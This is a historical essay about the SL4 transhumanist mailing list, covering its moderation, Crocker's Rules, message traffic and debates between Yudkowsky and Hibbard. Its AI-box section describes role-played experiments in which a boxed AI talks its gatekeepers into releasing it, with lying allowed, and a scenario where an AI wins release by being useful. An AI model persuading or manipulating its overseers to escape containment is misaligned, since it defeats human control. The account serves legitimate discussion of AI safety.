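Both lists expected members to know the basics already, but for different reasons. The 1999 charter treated the Singularity as an agreed goal and focused discussion on what members could do about it that week. SL4 treated it as a familiar idea, and members were free to argue over what it would involve. In his 2002 chat invitation, Yudkowsky did not require SL4's advanced topics to be practical. The basics included much that outsiders would have found advanced. Nanotechnology and uploading were only SL3 on the scale in the list's name, so the list was not meant for readers who still needed persuading that such things were worth discussing.

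SL4 therefore covered a much wider range of subjects. Timelines describes it as a list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). In April 2002 Yudkowsky announced on the list a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a theoretical paper on how minds work. The 1999 charter had allowed members to announce a site or a book, but it did not provide for long arguments about the theory of intelligence unless someone was proposing a business or project based on it.

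The first list was for people who acted to make the Singularity more likely, while the name SL4 did not exclude sceptics or people with no plans to act. The practical work that the first list had tried to organise was now organised elsewhere. The institute could take donations and employ people, and in October 2002 it set up a separate mailing list for its volunteers.

Neither list was very welcoming to beginners. Under the 1999 charter, they were to receive "gentle referral" to the Extropians. SL4 eventually had a chat room, which the list's 2004 page about it describes as much less formal than the mailing list and, unlike the list, "sometimes newbie-friendly". SL4 warned newcomers there that their questions might be answered by a stranger who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish". The room ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute's chat room, and many people used both.

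One custom from the 1999 charter, the JOIN message, survived in SL4. Under the charter, new members could use it to give their profession, location or social class, the resources they were willing to contribute, and the projects that interested them. They could also submit a draft with their application. In May 2003, Norm Wilson introduced himself to SL4 in much the same way in *JOIN* (Wilson, 2003). He had founded a small company that specialised in parsing, the analysis of text by computer, and wanted to contribute to AI in areas close to his expertise.

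Wilson came to the list through its public archives, which the earlier privacy rules would not have allowed. He had discovered the Singularity a few years before by clicking on a Yahoo link labelled "What is the meaning of life?", and had since kept "a passive eye" on the subject by browsing SL4's archives. The paper on levels of organization then renewed his interest enough for him to offer help. In 1999 Yudkowsky had calculated that people who were merely curious would take more from a list than they gave it. Wilson had been merely curious for several years, and reading the archives helped turn him into a volunteer.

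## How the list was moderated

Yudkowsky had been running SL4 for nine months when he explained his views on moderation in an argument about the Extropians list. In the autumn of 2000 people were joining that list to cause trouble, and its managers introduced an approval procedure for newcomers. The procedure was a stop-gap, More said, and he assured one subscriber that renewing members whom the managers knew had nothing to worry about. On 3 November Yudkowsky replied that the procedure would kill the list. He thought the list was useful mainly as a place for futurists to meet, which was his first reason for staying, and he expected barriers to entry to stop it from being one.

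He wrote that the list needed moderators who were "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have", or filtering software that did not exist yet. He also wanted someone to check each new poster's first five messages before they went out. The managers could then judge newcomers by what they wrote, without asking for their physical addresses.

He had been much stricter in April 1999, when applicants to the Singularitarian list had to show him what they could contribute. That list was for a small working group, which could turn strangers away with little loss, but SL4 was a meeting place and depended on them.

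Brian Atkins, Yudkowsky's co-founder at the Singularity Institute, disagreed with him the same evening. He pointed out that More had promised the measure was temporary. He thought bolder moderators would act too late, because a troublemaker could send any number of messages before anyone noticed. He also thought a troublemaker who was thrown out could sign up again five minutes later with a different Hotmail account. He expected the five-message check to fail too, because a determined troublemaker would send five harmless messages and start insulting people in the sixth.

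The two measures work better together, though Atkins was right about each one alone. Anyone who came back under a new address would have to write five more acceptable messages before the next outburst, which is a lot of work for a small reward. The check would also catch people who were careless rather than malicious, since they would not think to hide it. It would take some of the moderators' time, but far less than reading all sixty or so messages a day. Yudkowsky proposed it for the Extropians, and it is uncertain whether SL4 ever held back newcomers' messages this way.

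### A "topic focus" list

On 8 February 2002, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. On a free speech list, members can post what they like unless there is a special reason to stop them. On a topic focus list, a message can be true, polite and well argued but still not belong, though its author can post it elsewhere.

He warned that moderation might extend to the chat channel, then added "Or not", because he did not yet know whether live conversation needed it in the same way. Chat might need less, since a stray remark there reaches only the people present, while an email goes to every subscriber and stays in the archive.

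Politics was taking up space on the Extropians' list again, and on 14 April, two months after the first chat, Yudkowsky wrote to them that moderation was the only way he knew to keep a list free of politics and pseudoscience. As an example, he quoted a moderator's warning from "a certain mailing list that shall go unnamed", replacing the names of the list and the moderator with asterisks, then admitted that he was not fooling anyone. The list was almost certainly SL4, since the Singularitarian list had no moderation of this kind. The moderator was probably Yudkowsky himself, though someone else may have shared the job.

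The moderator divided the warning into three parts and labelled each with the role he was writing in. In the first, written "as moderator", he reminded members that this was not the Extropians list and that political issues without "*direct* futuristic content" were not appropriate. He accepted that politics might affect the Singularity, but said the list was specialised and there were better places to discuss politics. In the second part, he gave his opinion "in personal capacity". He argued that human beings pay far more attention to factional politics than it deserves because they evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, and that a Singularitarian could usually affect the future more by other means. He described politics as a real phenomenon with real effects when seen from outside, but "a sport with teams" when seen from inside. In the third part, again writing as moderator, he told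 members that they could have a favourite team, which might even be the best one for the Singularity, but asked them not to cheer for it on the list.

Under this test, a proposal to regulate nanotechnology would probably have been acceptable, but the Extropians' August 2000 argument over American gun law would not have been.

Separating the roles made it clear which sentences were orders, so a member could reject the theory about hunter-gatherers without defying a moderator. But the arrangement was not entirely fair, because the moderator gave his own view of politics in the same message that closed the subject, and anyone who answered him at length risked breaking the new rule.

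He also gave the warning "immediately", according to Yudkowsky, when the discussion was only threatening to turn political. Members had evidently already received the messages that prompted it, so the list's moderators did not approve every post in advance. Speed matters when moderating after the fact because each reply invites more replies. The warning did not mention private settlement or appeal of the kind the Extropy Institute's 1998 procedure had offered.

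A member who heeded a warning faced no further consequences. The heaviest penalty was removal from the list, which Yudkowsky imposed on one member in 2006.

He justified all this as a way to keep good writers. He told the Extropians that an unmoderated list would fill up with irrelevant material until "the real posters" left. He said he would be sorry if that happened to their list, but it would mean only that the list was sick, and transhumanism would continue in other forums. In 2000 he had worried that barriers would keep people from joining the list. He now worried that people would leave if it was not moderated, but both times he wanted the managers to let people in and then control what they posted.

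### Crocker's Rules

SL4's website had a short text on how bluntly members could speak to one another, which the topic rule did not settle. The text explained Crocker's Rules, a declaration people could choose to make.

Someone who declares Crocker's Rules lets others write to them as informatively as possible, without trying to be nice. They accept full responsibility for their own mind, so if a message offends them, it is their own fault. Anyone may call them a moron and claim to be doing them a favour. According to the text, this would be a favour, because people are usually too afraid to tell others they are wrong. Two people who follow the rules should be able to tell each other everything relevant in the shortest possible time.

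The permission works in only one direction. If Alice has declared Crocker's Rules and Bob has not, Bob can tell Alice that her AI design is idiotic, but her declaration does not entitle her to say the same of his. She also cannot complain that this is unfair, since she made the declaration to get more information for herself and Bob promised nothing in return. The text describes the rules as a discipline rather than a privilege, and advises people not to declare them unless they have the self-control to live by them.

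The rules are named after Lee Daniel Crocker, an Extropian who was later active on Wikipedia, but the definition is largely Yudkowsky's. In *Crocker's Rules*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians on 28 September that he had "always construed" the rules as a personal declaration, so the name must already have been in use. He took them to mean "Anyone can say anything they want to me", not "I can say anything I want to anyone", and declared that he was following them himself. He hoped the habit would spread and drive out a "sick culture" of manners based on social dominance and fear of retribution.

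Finney objected within the hour. He wrote that almost nobody follows such rules, so anyone who did would constantly give offence and waste time repairing the damage. Many who tried to follow them would still feel hurt but hide it from others or even themselves, which could lead to resentment. He thought politeness existed for a reason, and preferred a maxim from the design of computer protocols, "be conservative in what you send and be liberal in what you accept".

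Crocker replied that he tried to follow the same maxim, but that some listeners were so fragile that they stifled communication altogether. He wanted to change one word of Finney's conclusion, to say that politeness had *evolved* for good reasons, and added, "So did pain. That doesn't mean we can't transcend both."

This answer is incomplete. The original purpose of something that evolved may no longer matter, but Crocker still had to show that this was true of politeness. A subscriber called Dale argued that even in the "fabulous technofuture", many agents would be competing for limited resources and would still need some way to avoid humiliating and antagonising one another. Dale also questioned whether a message has a "simple honest content" separate from its tone, since showing contempt for an audience also communicates something to it.

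Crocker accepted that nobody could escape the social implications of language, though he regretted it. He imagined a scale of tolerance from one, where speakers must apologise for every offence, however slight or unintended, to ten, where listeners must put up with anything. He placed society at four or five and himself at eight or nine. He thought listeners had "a positive obligation to be tolerant" of speech they disliked, though they did not have to go on listening.

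Crocker's view differed from the one that SL4 later published under his name. He described what listeners in general owe to speakers. Yudkowsky's version covers only what one person has agreed to put up with, and gives that person no claim on anyone else. This version is easier to defend because it requires only those who volunteer to tolerate rudeness.

For much of the thread, participants missed this distinction. One subscriber concluded that the rules could work only if both sides agreed to them, and mentioned a theory that manners began as a way to prevent violence. Yudkowsky replied that the rules were "a mental discipline, not an agreement", and that other people could be as rude to him as they liked, whether or not they followed the rules. He doubted the theory because people had historically been polite to their superiors and equals but not to their inferiors.

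Yudkowsky told Finney that the rules were "about what you read, not what you write". He compared them to a sticker on a computer protocol promising that nothing anyone sent could crash it, which would not entitle the protocol to send out nonsense. This answered Finney's point about giving offence but not his point about hidden hurt, which Yudkowsky conceded. He did not want anyone to adopt the rules under peer pressure, because people who were not ready might permanently damage their chances of learning the discipline. Putting the text on SL4's website made such pressure somewhat more likely, even though the text included a warning to unready readers to hold back.

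Dan Fabulich argued that the rules would undermine courtesy even if they governed only what people read. If the rules were as good as their supporters believed, he wrote, everyone ought to follow them, and those who did not must be lazy or stupid. He argued that believers in the rules would in practice stop being polite, because it is much harder to be polite to people you consider inferior than to equals. Yudkowsky answered that by the same argument it would be wrong not to be an Olympic swimmer. He said that he meant "discipline" in the sense of a skill with its own subject matter, like mathematics or bridge-building, and that he was still struggling to master some mental disciplines himself.

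He was right that lacking a skill is not a moral failing, but Fabulich had noticed a real risk. People don't think less of a colleague who swims poorly, whereas on a list that prized clear thinking, claiming exceptional mental control could easily become a mark of rank.

### What the rules did not excuse

Crocker's Rules did not protect messages that were off topic. On the second morning of the thread, Yudkowsky (1999) announced that he had put a subscriber called Goddard in his killfile, a list of senders whose mail the reader's email program deletes. Goddard had sent the Extropians a high-priority message, full of capital letters and exclamation marks, on a subject that most of them were sick of. Yudkowsky would still accept private messages, because he did not believe in cutting off responses.

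Forty-four minutes later Yudkowsky explained the limits of the rules. Members could not complain "I am offended; therefore you should not post", but they could still object that a message did not belong on the list. He thought such objections would be necessary for as long as a list worked by "fencing off a virtual location". His alternative was collaborative filtering, in which readers' ratings determine what other readers see.

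A killfile works well for the reader who sets it up, but it doesn't filter anyone else's mail. Newcomers, who have not yet learned whom to ignore, get every message. A moderator could protect all subscribers at once, but this meant that one person's judgement of what belonged on the list replaced each subscriber's own.

Crocker's Rules are also harder to apply on a mailing list. When Bob calls Alice's design idiotic, every subscriber receives the insult, though only Alice has agreed to such bluntness. The others may find it unpleasant or become more cautious about posting their own designs. The rules therefore suit private correspondence better than a public list, where someone still has to decide how much bluntness other readers should have to see.

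### A beginner asks whether AI is possible

If a newcomer had asked SL4 in the spring of 2002 whether a machine could ever really think, given that computers only follow instructions, the question would have been below the list's starting point, because even AI equal to a human was only SL3. SL4 was still more open than the Singularitarian list, where Yudkowsky could have sent the newcomer back to the Extropians.

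Going by the warning about politics, a moderator would probably have replied that the question was reasonable but that other forums suited it better. The Extropians list was the obvious choice, and the chat room was another. Members who had begun to answer at length would also have had to stop, since they were rehashing the basics, but they could continue by private email. If the newcomer kept asking on the list, the moderator could remove them for ignoring a warning, not for doubting that AI was possible.

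Crocker's Rules would have made little difference. A newcomer who had not declared them would have been owed the same courtesy as anyone else. If the newcomer had declared them, members could have called the question ignorant, but it would still have been off topic, and even a rude reply would have added to everyone else's email.

If the newcomer had read Yudkowsky's draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" and argued that one step in its account of the mind could never run on a computer, the message would have been just what the list was for, even if it also concluded that AI was impossible. The rule against basics required critics to learn the list's own theories first, whatever their conclusions. That is fair to ask of someone who wants experts to reply, but it also favours people who already find those theories plausible, because few others will take the trouble to read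 them.

### The cost of leaving out the basics

Crocker had argued that no assumption should be exempt from criticism. In *Crocker's Rules vs. Love*, he observed that when Extropians questioned death, God or central planning, other people felt attacked, mostly out of fear of the unfamiliar. He said the same thing was happening to him because he had questioned politeness. "We are all radicals here", he wrote, and he asked why the group should not examine politeness as critically as other assumptions. A sceptic on SL4 could have asked the same about the assumption that machines would one day outthink people.

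Basic questions are sometimes the best ones. Readers needed no specialist knowledge to understand Hanson's objection about extra researchers in the 1998 Vinge discussion. A better example would be a challenge to Yudkowsky's early belief, which he later gave up, that a superintelligence was bound to be good. That challenge would have been off topic on the Singularitarian list, because he had barred ethics there.

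SL4 had no such ban on ethics, and its members could argue about what a superintelligence would want. They also had good reason not to reargue the basics every week. Someone who has answered the same question twenty times is likely to stop reading, and the list then loses a person who could have answered harder ones. Doubters could post their objections on the Extropians list, where many SL4 members would see them.

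There, however, they would have to compete with threads about guns, tofu and every other subject. On SL4 the moderators decided what counted as basic, and the chief moderator, Yudkowsky, worked for an institute whose whole purpose assumed that AI could be built. This could affect his decisions even if he acted in good faith, because an objection to a belief that someone has held for years can easily sound elementary to them, whether or not they have ever answered it. People who rejected the list's premises also had less reason to stay. The more of them left, the weaker the remaining members' agreement was as evidence for those premises.

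## The busiest years, 2001 to 2005

SL4 carried about a tenth as much mail as the Extropians list. Its web archive numbered messages in sequence, as the Extropians archive did, and one from August 2006 is number 15895. That is an average of about 200 messages a month since February 2000, or six to seven a day, few enough for an ordinary subscriber to read them all.

Other links show how the posting rate changed. Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, links to message 4935, from July 2002. Michael Wilson's *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is message 9898. Three more numbered messages date from the autumn of 2005, Justin Corwin's *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees* and Wilson's *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* and *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*.

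| Period | Messages | Estimated monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2000 to July 2002 | 4,935 | 170 |
| July 2002 to 1 October 2004 | 4,963 | 190 |
| 1 October 2004 to 7 September 2005 | 2,307 | 205 |
| 7 September to 24 October 2005 | 386 | 250 |
| 24 October 2005 to August 2006 | 3,304 | 340 |

If the messages in these totals were spread evenly within each period, the list received about 2,000 in 2001, 2,100 in 2002, 2,200 in 2003, 2,300 in 2004 and 2,800 in 2005. These are all estimates, and those for 2001 and 2002 are the weakest because there is no dated number within the first 29 months. The peak probably came at the very end of these years or just after them, when the list averaged about eleven messages a day, twice its early rate.

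Gordon Seidoh Worley, who came to SL4 from the Extropians, instead remembers the list starting to die down after a couple of years, around the time members began meeting in live chat. The totals rule out a lasting decline that early, but not a temporary one. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) links to some then-recent SL4 messages using an older numbering that restarted each month. The links show that the list received about 98 messages in July 2002 by the evening of the 6th, or some sixteen a day, and roughly ninety in the first eight days or so of March. If the whole first half of 2002 was that busy, a return to six a day would have felt like dying down.

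Both samples, however, come from weeks when members had an unusual experiment to argue about, and SL4's traffic was always uneven. In September 2005 the list received 198 messages in thirteen days, then 188 in the next thirty-four. Worley may also have been remembering when the people he knew best stopped posting, which message counts don't measure.

### What members used the list for

The Singularity Institute needed readers for its long, difficult drafts, and few people outside this circle would have read them. In April 2001 it released an "open commentary" version of "Friendly AI" to the "academic and futurist communities" before any official launch. The draft ran to 740 kilobytes, or more than 100,000 words. It included chapters on why selfishness is a product of evolution that an AI need not share, and on how an AI might correct its programmers' mistakes. Yudkowsky asked readers to check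 an index of frequently asked questions before commenting, because the institute had "already heard quite a few questions". The later edition, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, kept the same two aims of describing the design of a benevolent AI and analysing how its psychology would differ from a human's.

People outside the institute also shared their work on the list. In the autumn of 2004 Bostrom told the list that he had finished an essay, half-written since 2001, on how evolution towards apparently higher forms of life could end badly. Wilson thanked him on 1 October and replied to at least seven other people in the same message. He discussed whether a perfectly rational mind would have conscious experiences and whether free will is an illusion, and said he thought nobody could outrun a hostile AI in a spaceship.

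Wilson's message is typical of how the regulars wrote. He was confident and often rude ("Repeat after me"), joked that a bad enough mistake in AI design might end with giant tentacle monsters levelling Tokyo, and assumed that his readers knew the institute's abbreviations. He also used the shock levels to limit the discussion. When another member asked whether the loss of free will would threaten the legal system, Wilson replied that the legal consequences of AI were "an SL3- topic", meaning Shock Level Three or below, though he answered the moral half of the question at length. He was writing as an ordinary participant, so members had evidently learned to apply the list's threshold to one another without waiting for a moderator.

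By 2005 SL4 had smaller lists around it, much as the Extropians had in 1998. Wilson and a few others had been discussing AI design on one called seedaiwannabees, named after "seed AI", an AI that can improve its own design. Wilson had written there that the first artificial general intelligence, a machine able to think about any subject, might well be the work of "one mad genius" with a team of assistants. On 7 September Corwin copied the passage to SL4 because he wanted its "wider readership" to join in. He argued that one person would get stuck, lose interest in the dull parts or make mistakes that nobody caught. He gave the example of Google, where the two founders had a simple idea but other people designed the file system and computer clusters that determined what the company could do with it.

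Two weeks later Wilson was arguing with Goertzel over whether a working AI would have to depend on complex behaviour that its designers could not predict. He said the debate was "past the point of diminishing returns", then restated his position in numbered points. In October he was arguing about formal methods with another member, Richard Loosemore. These exchanges account for some of the traffic in the table, and much of September's discussion was about the predictability of AI.

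Live chat made it easier for members to socialise. The first session was on Saturday 9 February 2002 at 5.30 pm Eastern time, and Yudkowsky invited anyone "interested in meeting the folks who hang out on SL4". Members lived in several countries, and most could not have met any other way. Worley remembers the chat as a lot of fun and a huge waste of time, and thinks it brought people closer together than the list had. Any two people could also open a private channel, and within a month Yudkowsky was using one for an experiment.

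### The AI-box experiments

Many people who worried about a dangerous AI thought they could control it by building it in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, and keeping it there until it had convinced them it was safe. Yudkowsky thought this would fail however good the hardware was, because a mind far cleverer than ours could persuade its guards to release it.

The question had already come up in June 2001, in a thread that a former reader remembers from SL4. Jimmy Wales, who had helped to start Wikipedia that January, imagined visiting such an AI for half an hour. He would carry no key, and could threaten to put eleven bullets through its processor. Carl Feynman replied that it is easy to keep an AI in a box if nobody ever means to let it out. He imagined five visitors who come away with stock tips, advice that saves a marriage, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis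 (then unsolved), a spiritual message and a cure for schizophrenia. The AI never asks for anything, but soon the visitors and their followers are begging for its release, and somebody gives in. Feynman concluded that the AI had to be friendly from the start. His argument is more convincing because it required only that the AI be useful, not that it have "spooky mental control".

Yudkowsky's experiment tested the stronger claim that an AI could get out of its box by talk alone. He would play the AI, and someone who believed a box could hold one would play the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and McFadzean, the manager of the Extropians list, for $20 in July. Both let him out. Russell reported his result to SL4 on 8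 March and McFadzean on 5 July, according to the article *AI-box experiment* on an unsympathetic wiki. Yudkowsky later said the second game took about four hours, because the AI's player could continue for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to listen.

The only rules agreed beforehand were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second game Yudkowsky wrote a fuller protocol for anyone who wanted to try:

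- The AI's player may lie, and may use any form of persuasion inside the game, but may not offer the gatekeeper's player real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must choose to release the AI. Tricking someone into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does smuggling out a dangerous blueprint.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can refuse for any reason or none, and can even drop out of character.
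- The AI's player decides the results of any test inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and it works.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules too late to use them in the first two games. He also advised players to announce the game and the stake in a public forum beforehand, and to have the loser announce the result. SL4 had been that forum in 2002. His record of the two games consists of seven messages in the list's archive and depends on the word of two gatekeepers whom other members knew.

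When Yudkowsky told the Extropians about the results on 6 July, subscriber Michael Wiik called the exercise ridiculous because the AI's player could lie about accepting the rules. Yudkowsky answered that only the gatekeeper could declare the AI free, so cheating would not help without the gatekeeper's consent. He wrote that the game was meant to refute people who could not imagine anything an AI might say to change their minds. One game is enough for that purpose, but it is much weaker evidence of how often boxing an AI would fail.

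Finney was impressed but asked how committed the gatekeepers had been. They had said they were firm, but he wanted to know what they imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they wanted the AI kept in the box at all. He suggested that before the next game, other people question the gatekeeper in public and supply reasons for holding out. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page. Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, wanted to try the game on his role-playing group, perhaps with a committee of gatekeepers. Yudkowsky asked him to label any such result as role-playing, because players of a game expect both sides to have a fair chance, whereas in the experiment it would have been acceptable for the AI's side to have no chance.

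Another subscriber asked to see the conversations. Yudkowsky refused, because he thought readers would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and keep believing that a box could hold an AI. The worry was reasonable, since an argument fitted to one person often looks weak to others. But secrecy kept readers from learning whether he had used the same argument twice, or whether the gatekeepers had stayed in character. Nobody outside the two conversations could rule out that a gatekeeper who shared Yudkowsky's fears had released the AI to make other people take those fears seriously. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

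He later played three more games, after people who had heard of the first two began offering him stakes of up to $5,000. He did not think these challengers sincerely believed that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him. He beat Carl Shulman, lost to Russell Wallace and to a player called D. Alex, and then stopped, explaining that he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose". Wallace wrote afterwards that he had taken the question of release seriously throughout but had never been close to agreeing.

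Yudkowsky therefore won both games with small stakes and one of the three with large stakes. This pattern could easily be luck, since three wins distributed at random among five games would include both small-stakes games three times in ten. But people may also hold out better when they have more to lose, which would support Finney's doubts about the first two gatekeepers.

According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, Corwin played the AI 26 times, with no time limit and against people he had approached himself, and many but not all of them let him out. A former SL4 reader remembers that he reported on the games to the list and included part of a transcript, which was more than Yudkowsky ever released. Twenty-six games are better evidence than Yudkowsky's five, but the two series are hard to combine. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had volunteered, and the first two were defending a position they had argued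 for, whereas Corwin could choose whom to approach. His gatekeepers also could not win just by waiting, because the games had no time limit.

Years later, when a poster in the *Eclipse Phase* thread suspected a hoax, a contributor called Arenamontanus, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity. But he wanted someone to repeat the experiment properly and publish it, so that academics could cite it as more than an anecdote. He also passed on a colleague's counterexample, that prisoners presumably ask to be let out all the time but rarely succeed, because a guard works within a system that checks decisions and punishes disloyalty. Yudkowsky's protocol left the decision to one gatekeeper, though he listed committees among the variations that others might try and said he did not have time to test them himself.

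### Yudkowsky's frustration

According to the history page on LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky often expressed annoyance and disappointment, on the list and in the chat, that members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Worley says he was one of the pupils, and that his mistakes in one exchange frustrated Yudkowsky so much that Yudkowsky ended up writing a guide to the theorem.

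The AI-box results can illustrate what Yudkowsky wanted people to do. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that a skilled talker can usually persuade sincere gatekeepers to let the AI out, and that a win for the AI is eight times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The odds start at one to four, and a single win multiplies them by eight, to two to one, or about 67 per cent. But if the gatekeeper may have been half-hearted, a win would be fairly likely either way. If it is only twice as likely when the claim is true, the odds rise to just one to two, or about 33 per cent. Finney's question about commitment was therefore a good one by Yudkowsky's own standard, but outsiders could not settle it without the transcripts.

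After the teaching failed, Yudkowsky went largely quiet on SL4 to work on AI safety directly. Worley remembers that he also stopped coming to the chat, and that the channel then faded. Neither account dates his withdrawal exactly, and it was only partial. Wilson was still replying to his posts in October 2004, and Yudkowsky kept his authority over the list. Traffic on the list kept growing even though he posted less. In September 2005, Wilson answered Goertzel's criticisms by setting out the Singularity Institute's position along with his own.

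## Disputes and bans, 2003 to 2006

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a critic of the Singularity Institute, argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 in 2003 and again in 2006 without being removed from the list. Richard Loosemore, another critic of the institute, who had debated formal methods with Wilson in the autumn of 2005, was removed in August 2006.

### Hibbard on politics and regulation, May 2003

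Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) made four objections to "Creating Friendly AI" and two related documents. (SIAI was the institute's abbreviation.) He sent the critique to SL4 and another list, AGI, on 9 May.

Hibbard's main complaint was that the institute ignored politics. It expected any rules that Congress made for AI to be "completely unworkable", and relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be best able to make an AI friendly. Hibbard answered that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also thought researchers would not have the final say, because the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and the corporations and governments that owned them would make the AIs value what they themselves valued, which was profit or military power. He argued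 that only a strong public movement could force those owners to protect everyone else, and that a government agency would have to monitor AI and enforce the rules.

Hibbard also objected that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself. He argued that an AI could apply the definition of friendliness only after becoming superintelligent, which left programmers to choose the values it learned from until then. Finally, he thought the institute's model of the mind depended too much on Bayesian reasoning and neglected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

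Yudkowsky replied point by point just after midnight that night. On politics he wrote, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could pick ones that fairly represented humanity, while anyone who did not would probably destroy the world by accident, whatever values they had in mind. He listed and rejected six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, including that AIs would improve gradually and at about the same rate everywhere, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. He allowed that regulating programs that could not rapidly improve themselves might be "ordinary politics", but he was not worried about those programs.

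He conceded more on the theory, calling "Creating Friendly AI" "confessedly incomplete", agreeing that it was alarming not to have the full specification, and accepting that the theory would not be finished until it covered how to teach the AI. He rejected alternatives to Bayesian reasoning, comparing the search for one to building a perpetual motion machine, though he added that he could be wrong.

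Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone skilled enough to build a Friendly AI would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. This answer on politics was weaker than it looked, because it relied on the good character of a few able people, and Hibbard's objection was that nobody should rely on that.

Goertzel suggested that the two sides' real disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. If it reached superintelligence almost at once, regulators would have no time to act, while a slow rise would give them many chances. In a message of 26 May, Hibbard agreed that timing mattered and predicted years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He set out three policies: prohibit AI, leave it alone, or regulate it. He attributed the policy of leaving it alone to the institute and "most members of the SL4 mailing list". He thought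 prohibition was impossible and put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He answered nine objections, including that outlaw projects would overtake law-abiding ones. He expected that having to hide their computers and staff would slow outlaws, and thought the government might fund a safe project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He conceded that regulating the research of 2003 would do more harm than good.

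No moderator intervenes in the messages Hibbard kept on his website, and he described the exchange as "a lively discussion". This fits the 2002 warning, which excluded politics only when it had no direct bearing on the future. The institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did.

Hibbard nevertheless accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public", and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. As examples he linked to one message by Samantha Atkins and one by Yudkowsky. One of the objections he listed, in his wording, was that government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs, which gives the charge a little support. Yudkowsky's reply of 10 May gives it less support. He doubted the competence of governments and saw nothing for the public to vote on, but he also wanted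 an AI that represented the whole species and did not permanently fix the morality of one civilisation. Leaving voters out of that plan is open to objection, but it does not necessarily show contempt for them.

### The smiley faces, June 2006

The argument resumed when Yudkowsky circulated drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was co-editing. Hibbard objected to the chapter on AI, and Loosemore had already attacked part of the one on errors of judgement.

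The AI chapter quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard proposed building simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He also told a story about a US Army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to detect cloudy days.

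Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, that a superintelligence would not mistake a smiley face for a person, and that he had since changed his design. In his 2004 version, the machine would keep learning what counted as a happy human, guided by whether humans agreed with it.

In his reply of 6 June, Yudkowsky explained why he had singled Hibbard out. The book's editors wanted him to quote particular people, but most people with similar views had expressed them only in conversation or on email lists. He thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standard of a journal article, but Hibbard had published in a journal. He promised that "no matter what else happens in this conversation" he would include a footnote linking to Hibbard's response. He then asked subscribers what they thought would be fair.

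Six days later Yudkowsky gave a fuller version of the technical argument, which depended on the difference between telling two things apart and sorting them as someone else would. Suppose an AI learns from three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as bad. Later it meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The rules "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit the first set perfectly, but they classify the smiley faces differently. A cleverer AI will distinguish a smiley face from a person more clearly, but it cannot learn from the pictures which rule its makers intended. By the time it is powerful enough to manufacture smiley faces, it will be too late to correct it.

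Hibbard answered on 15 June that the example was unfair to reinforcement learning, which describes a general problem rather than a particular algorithm. He argued that human brains work by reinforcement learning and people still agree on what a human being is, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to agree too. He called the scenario inconsistent because it imagined a system intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

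Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here. An AI can know exactly what people mean by "happy" and still pursue something else if its rewards trained it to. Hibbard's revised design still had this problem, since the AI might come to value the sound of agreement. Yudkowsky had already imagined it building molecular speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard had a stronger case about the quotation. Yudkowsky admitted that he would be "rightly offended" if someone presented "Creating Friendly AI" as his current view, which was close to Hibbard's complaint. He refused to replace the quotation because he found nothing in the 2004 paper that would introduce the idea as clearly, but he agreed to cite that paper and say that the design had changed.

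Yudkowsky was blunt in the exchange. He dismissed six proposed refinements as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic" and wrote that reinforcement learning "is not the true Way". But he also wrote that he was sorry and sympathised. Hibbard thanked him for the footnote but warned that he would still be dissatisfied if the example stayed as it was. He added that he had never doubted that Yudkowsky meant what he wrote.

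Again, no moderator appears in the saved messages. A moderator could have done little, because both men were copying their messages to three other lists, including the Extropians' list and the AGI list. Hibbard also had his own website and had been promised a footnote in the book, so removing him from SL4 would not have ended the dispute.

### Loosemore and the Linda problem

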